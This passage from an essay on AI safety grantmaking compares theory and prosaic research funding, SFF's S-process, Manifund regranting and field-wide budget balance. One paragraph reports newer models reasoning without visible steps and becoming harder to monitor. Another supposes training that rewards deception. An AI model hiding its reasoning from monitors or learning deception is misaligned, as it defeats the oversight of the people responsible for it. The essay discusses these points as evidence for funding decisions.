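| After two years | Chance that the theory succeeds | Expected good from three more years of theory | Good from three years of prosaic research |
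|---|---|---|---|
| The theorists have the result | 40% | 40 units | 9 units |
| They don't have it | About 7% | About 7 units | 9 units |

The funder should continue with the theory if it has the result and switch to prosaic research if it doesn't. This plan produces 21.4 units on average, slightly more than funding the theory for all five years regardless of the result. With a fixed share for theory, the funder couldn't switch and would have to find another theoretical project, even if none was as good as the prosaic one.

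The larger a fixed share is, the more often it would pay for weak projects. The Alignment Project seems to have had more good proposals than money, since OpenAI's contribution allowed it to fund more projects that had already passed review. But a 20% share of Coefficient Giving's $1 billion would be $200 million a year, more than five times the Alignment Project's whole fund. Resolution warns that the field is short of experienced people who could help start new organisations, and that it may itself be competing for them.

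There may also be too few independent judges of theory. Resolution's founders include members of the UK AISI team that ran the Alignment Project, and its grant includes some money to pass on to other researchers. If most theory funding depends on a small group, giving theory a larger share of the budget could just give that group's tastes more influence. A funder that wants to back theory as a whole would need advisers who disagree about which theories are promising.

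### What evidence should move the share?

Some evidence that seems to favour theory also makes prosaic work more urgent. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. A theorist could take this as a sign that current safety methods weaken as models improve, but Anthropic's team took it as a reason to work faster on tools that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

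A funder would learn more from seeing how long the new tools last. If monitors designed for one generation of models keep working on the next few, the funder has reason to trust that prosaic methods can keep up, and should move money towards them. If researchers have to replace the monitors every few months and each replacement catches less, the funder should move money towards theory.

Theory deserves more money when its warnings come true. For example, theorists might predict that a training method will reward deception once models pass a given level of ability. If experimenters later find this in a large model, a funder should take the theorists' other warnings more seriously. It should give even more weight to cases where an AI company changes its training because of a theoretical result. Irving hopes Resolution will provide such evidence by showing that one training method fails where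 another succeeds, first in a proof or a small experiment and then on the companies' own systems.

If theorists go two or three years without influencing how anyone trains AI, their share of the money should probably shrink, unless they have proved that a popular method can't work. Resolution counts finding such obstacles as a success, and it wants to be independent partly so that it can warn people loudly if it finds only obstacles. But if both solutions and obstacles count as successes, theorists could claim that almost any result justifies more funding. A funder should therefore ask them beforehand which results would make them give up on an approach.

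A funder can also compare the proposals that narrowly missed funding with those that narrowly received it. If the best rejected theoretical proposal looks better than the weakest prosaic grant, theory should get more money, and vice versa. Theorists and experimenters should both take part in the comparison, because each group is likely to be better at spotting weak proposals in its own field.

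## How have AI safety funders shared decisions among people with different views?

A funder that can't draw a clear line between theoretical and prosaic research can divide its money among people instead of subjects. It chooses several people who see the problem differently and lets each direct some of the grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which since 2019 has mostly distributed money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, does this with a simulation. Manifund, a website where people fund projects in public, gives individuals budgets.

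### The S-process

SFF's method is the S-process, short for "simulation process". As SFF (2025) describes it, the funder and a group of grant evaluators, known as recommenders, express their preferences as curves, and software turns the curves into grants. In outline:

1. For each application they evaluate, recommenders estimate how much good the first dollar would do and how the value of another dollar falls as the grant grows.
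2. The recommenders discuss the applications and revise their curves.
3. The funder draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much it values letting each of them direct a first dollar, and how that value falls as they direct more.
4. The software has the recommenders take turns giving out small sums. Each sum goes to the project that the recommender now values most, given what it has already received.
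5. The funder makes any final adjustments.

Suppose a funder has $600,000 and trusts a theorist and an experimenter equally. The theorist scores a proof project 10 and a testing lab 7. The experimenter scores the lab 10 and a monitoring project 7. Both lower a project's score by 2 for each $100,000 it receives.

| Turn | Who allocates | Current scores | Project that gets $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
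| 1 | Theorist | Proofs 10, lab 7 | Proofs |
| 2 | Experimenter | Lab 10, monitoring 7 | Lab |
| 3 | Theorist | Proofs 8, lab 5 | Proofs |
| 4 | Experimenter | Lab 8, monitoring 7 | Lab |
| 5 | Theorist | Proofs 6, lab 3 | Proofs |
| 6 | Experimenter | Lab 6, monitoring 7 | Monitoring |

The lab ends up with $200,000. If the two had received budgets of $300,000 each and never spoken, the theorist would have spent the last $100,000 on the lab, unaware that the experimenter was already paying for it.

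The S-process software never compares one person's scores with another's, so it doesn't need a common scale. The theorist could multiply all their scores by 1,000 without changing any grant. Claiming enormous stakes wins a recommender more money only if it persuades the funder. But a recommender can still gain by hiding enthusiasm for a project that others will probably fund.

SFF also includes a kind of blended estimate, the Synthetic Mean Recommender. This is a simulated participant whose curves average everyone else's, giving each person equal influence.

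### Tracks for particular values

In 2024 SFF added two tracks, one for fairness and one for freedom, each with recommenders who strongly hold that value. SFF's *S-Process Tracks* (2026) explains that in current politics the left or the right tends to champion certain values, so a process that relies on consensus can neglect them even if everyone would benefit from them. Neither track represents a view about timelines or about which alignment research works.

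The table shows how much each group of recommenders directed in the last two main rounds. The 2026 figures come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).

| Recommenders | 2025 | Planned for 2026 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $14.97m | $10–20m | $13.49m |
| Freedom Track | $13.99m | $2–4m | $31.22m |
| Fairness Track | $1.80m | $2–4m | $8.02m |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | $3.58m | No figure | $10.40m |
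| Total | $34.33m | $14–28m | $63.13m |

SFF distributed about $2 million in its first round, in late 2019. In its 2026 round, it recommended 115 grants. Tallinn is contributing $34.10 million toward these grants, and Dustin Moskovitz, who also funds most of Coefficient Giving's work, is contributing $29.03 million.

The Freedom Track directed about half the money in 2026, nearly eight times the top of its planned range. A track therefore guarantees that a view has some advocates, but it doesn't guarantee a fixed share of the money, because the funders decide how much each recommender directs after seeing the recommenders' arguments. A track's name also describes its grants only loosely. In 2025, Freedom Track recommenders directed $13.99 million, but applications aimed only at freedom received $1.11 million.

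An S-process has no built-in veto, so one recommender can direct money to a project that another considers harmful. In 2026 SFF asked nine outside organisations for non-binding opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose balance of good and harm was disputed. The company that runs the process admitted that its handling of the round had caused confusion and delays, and that it had not gone ahead with some grants recommenders supported.

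Recommenders can also draw curves that don't match their opinions. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, a participant in the 2026 round describes an experienced colleague whose curves at first implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million. The colleague changed some of them after an objection. The participant also complains that nobody follows applicants from year to year, but thinks SFF's grants probably do over half as much good as a better system could do with the same money.

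A newer platform is meant to fix some of these problems. In Oliver Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026), funders rank evaluators and evaluators rank projects. Funders who want to support the same project share the cost in proportion to their budgets. If one funder would give a project up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000, they share the first $100,000 and the second pays the rest. The platform has no tracks, and nobody can block anyone else's grant. The evaluators include Ngo, Yudkowsky and Soares. As of November 1, the platform's projected total for its first round was about $45 million in grants, but the results had not been published.

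### Regranting

In regranting, a funder gives individuals their own budgets, and each makes grants without needing the others' agreement. According to Manifund, the FTX Future Fund, a short-lived foundation backed by a cryptocurrency exchange, invented the model. Manifund has run its own AI safety regranting programme every year since 2023. Its *Where regrantors give* shows that 22 regrantors had given $5.1 million to 201 projects by mid-2026.

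Manifund's 13 regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025. For 2026, Manifund sought at least $2 million, enough to start 10 to 15 regrantors with $100,000 each (*Regranting in 2026*, 2026). If it raised its target of $5 million, it would start 15 proven regrantors with $200,000 each and 20 others with $50,000 each.

SFF does the same on a larger scale. Around 40 people each hold roughly $400,000 to $500,000 for quick "speculation grants" outside the main rounds, about $20 million in total.

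Manifund argues that many people know of a few excellent projects that others have missed, so their first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. This argument relies on diminishing returns to each person's grantmaking, so it would hold even if all the regrantors agreed about AI. Manifund looks for regrantors with good taste, spare time and access to promising projects, so any variety in their views is partly luck.

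### One enthusiast or two approvals

At Coefficient Giving, an investigator's grant needs the approval of one colleague, who can block it. With regranting or an S-process, one person who is enthusiastic about a grant and has a budget can usually fund it.

Suppose 12 evaluators each have an independent 10% chance of finding an unusual project outstanding. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. If one particular investigator and one particular colleague both had to find it outstanding, the chance would be 1%. The real difference is smaller, because colleagues often think alike and applicants can look for a sympathetic grantmaker. Bad projects also get 12 chances to impress someone, so a funder that relies on enthusiasts needs to choose its evaluators carefully.

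*Considerations against s-process philanthropy* points out other advantages of a foundation, which can act quickly, reason in private and steer the groups it funds, for example by making a grant conditional on a promise. Coefficient Giving's staff also help create organisations they think should exist, while recommenders mostly choose among the applications they receive.

### Do these methods fund different or better projects?

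SFF's 2025 results suggest that different recommenders fund different projects. Leaving aside the Synthetic Mean Recommender, 33 of the 88 grants drew on only one track, 46 on two and 9 on all three. Three recipients show how much the source of the money could vary:

| Recipient | Main Track | Freedom Track | Fairness Track | Synthetic Mean Recommender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI, a technical safety lab | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 |
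| PIBBSS, which studies intelligent behaviour in biological and social systems | $12,000 | $1,002,000 | $0 | $0 |
| SecureBio, a biosecurity group | $754,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

FAR.AI got most of its money from the average of everyone's curves, so it was closer to a compromise choice. PIBBSS depended almost entirely on the Freedom Track, and a funder using only the average might have given it much less. But an allocation of zero doesn't always mean that recommenders disliked a project, since someone else may already have given it as much as the recommenders thought it could use.

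Funders with different methods also often support the same groups. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists both Coefficient Giving and SFF among the lab's main supporters. In Manifund's 2025 regranting programme, seven of the eight best-funded projects received money from at least two regrantors. But some regrantors said they were filling gaps. Neel Nanda, for example, gave $60,000 to a fellowship for AI bloggers that he thought existing funders had overlooked.

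There is less evidence that the projects are *better*. Manifund's favourite example is Timaeus, a research group that got its first $143,000 from four regrantors in 2023. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which received a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Manifund estimates that if the regrants had been shares in a start-up, they would be worth $7.6 million, 53 times the original amount and more than its entire regranting budget up to that point.

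This shows that the regrantors found a promising group early. However, Manifund chose the example, and later fundraising measures whether other funders approve of a project, not whether it has made AI safer. By this standard, a regrant looks successful when Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, comes to agree with it. Useful work that Coefficient Giving continues to undervalue would look like a failure, even though finding such work is a main reason to give money to people with different views.

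A fair test would need a comparison group. Several funders could assess the same 100 applications by their usual methods, and independent reviewers could judge the projects two years later without knowing who had funded them. Lightcone Commons has already imported applications from Manifund and another fund, which would give the funders a starting point. SFF could also rerun an old round using only the Synthetic Mean Recommender, then examine the projects that would have lost their funding.

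### One funder's balance or the whole field's

A funder that wants 70% of alignment money to go to prosaic research and 30% to theory also has to decide whose spending counts toward that split. Suppose companies spend $180 million on prosaic research and nothing on theory, while other donors spend $20 million on prosaic research and $30 million on theory. The funder has $50 million of its own.

| What the funder tries to balance | Its prosaic grants | Its theory grants | Theory's share of the whole field |
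|---|---|---|---|
| Its own grants | $35m | $15m | 16% |
| All donors' grants | $50m | $0 | 11% |
| All spending, including companies' | $0 | $50m | 29% |

If the funder cares about how much research gets done, it should use the last row and give everything to theory, though theory would still fall slightly short of 30%. Balancing only its own grants would leave the field lopsided.

The funder may think a company's dollar does less good than a donor's, because companies can keep results secret or concentrate on problems that affect their products. If the funder counts each company dollar as half a dollar, prosaic research has $110 million before the funder gives anything. The best split of the funder's own money is then $27 million for theory and $23 million for prosaic research. A funder should find out what companies study and publish before relying on their spending totals.

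Other donors may also change their grants in response. If SFF gives $1 million to a lab that Good Ventures would otherwise have funded in full, Good Ventures can give the lab $1 million less. SFF has then in effect paid for whatever Good Ventures funds with the money it saved. *SFF is very suboptimal* criticizes recommenders for paying too little attention to this.

Coefficient Giving, the largest AI safety funder, has the most influence over the field's balance. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026) says that it almost always gives at least ten times as much to AI safety as any other funder. Its lead may be shrinking, since Manifund's rough estimates imply that its share of the listed funders' money will fall from about 72% in 2025 to about 54% in 2026. These figures leave out companies' own research, count some money twice and rely on plans that funders may not carry out.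 If they are roughly right, smaller funders together could soon offset some of Coefficient Giving's choices, but none could do so alone.

### Advice for small donors

Small donors should usually give everything to the best project they can find, as Karnofsky's advice about gifts of up to $100,000 implies. Their gifts are too small for returns to diminish much, and the rest of the field already provides variety.

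Suppose the funder in the example above has given its $50 million to theory, which now has $80 million, while prosaic research has $200 million. With logarithmic returns, equal stakes and a 70% credence in the prosaic view, the next million is worth 0.7/200 = 0.0035 in prosaic research and 0.3/80 = 0.00375 in theory. Theory is only 7% better, but it stays ahead until it receives another $5.7 million, so someone with $10,000 should give it all to theory.

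If 1,000 donors each give $10,000 based on the same calculation, together they will give more than is needed. Donors should check whether others have already filled the funding gap. Splitting each gift wouldn't help much, because they would all still be relying on old figures.

Donors who can't judge projects themselves could let someone whose judgement they trust choose for them. Manifund suggests regranting for people who give at least $50,000 a year and don't know the field well. Those who give less could follow an evaluator who explains their choices in public.

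### Too few grantmakers

Separate budgets need people to run them, and experienced grantmakers are scarce. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its impact. Manifund counts 43 Coefficient Giving grantmakers on AI-focused teams. If Coefficient Giving divided them evenly among four budgets, one for each combination of short or long timelines and prosaic or theoretical research, each budget would have about 11 people. Each group would still have to cover a wide range of projects, and would need some people who understood and shared its view.

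Part-time evaluators can ease the shortage. A theorist can spend a few weeks a year choosing grants without giving up research, and Manifund says that many of its best regrantors have worked at AI companies. Habryka expects new evaluators to need at least 40 to 50 hours for their first round. If 15 evaluators each worked only that long, they would direct $45 million at $60,000 to $75,000 per hour of work. Coefficient Giving's 43 AI grantmakers, each working about 1,800 hours a year, would direct $1 billion at about $13,000 per hour.

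The comparison overstates the advantage of part-time evaluators, because the minimum is probably too low and full-time staff do more than assess applications. Part-time evaluators may also miss problems that someone who has followed a group for years would notice. A funder could combine the two by having permanent staff check the facts about each applicant once, then letting several part-time evaluators with different views decide what those facts imply. Adding another view would then require a few dozen hours of an evaluator's time per round, instead of a new team.
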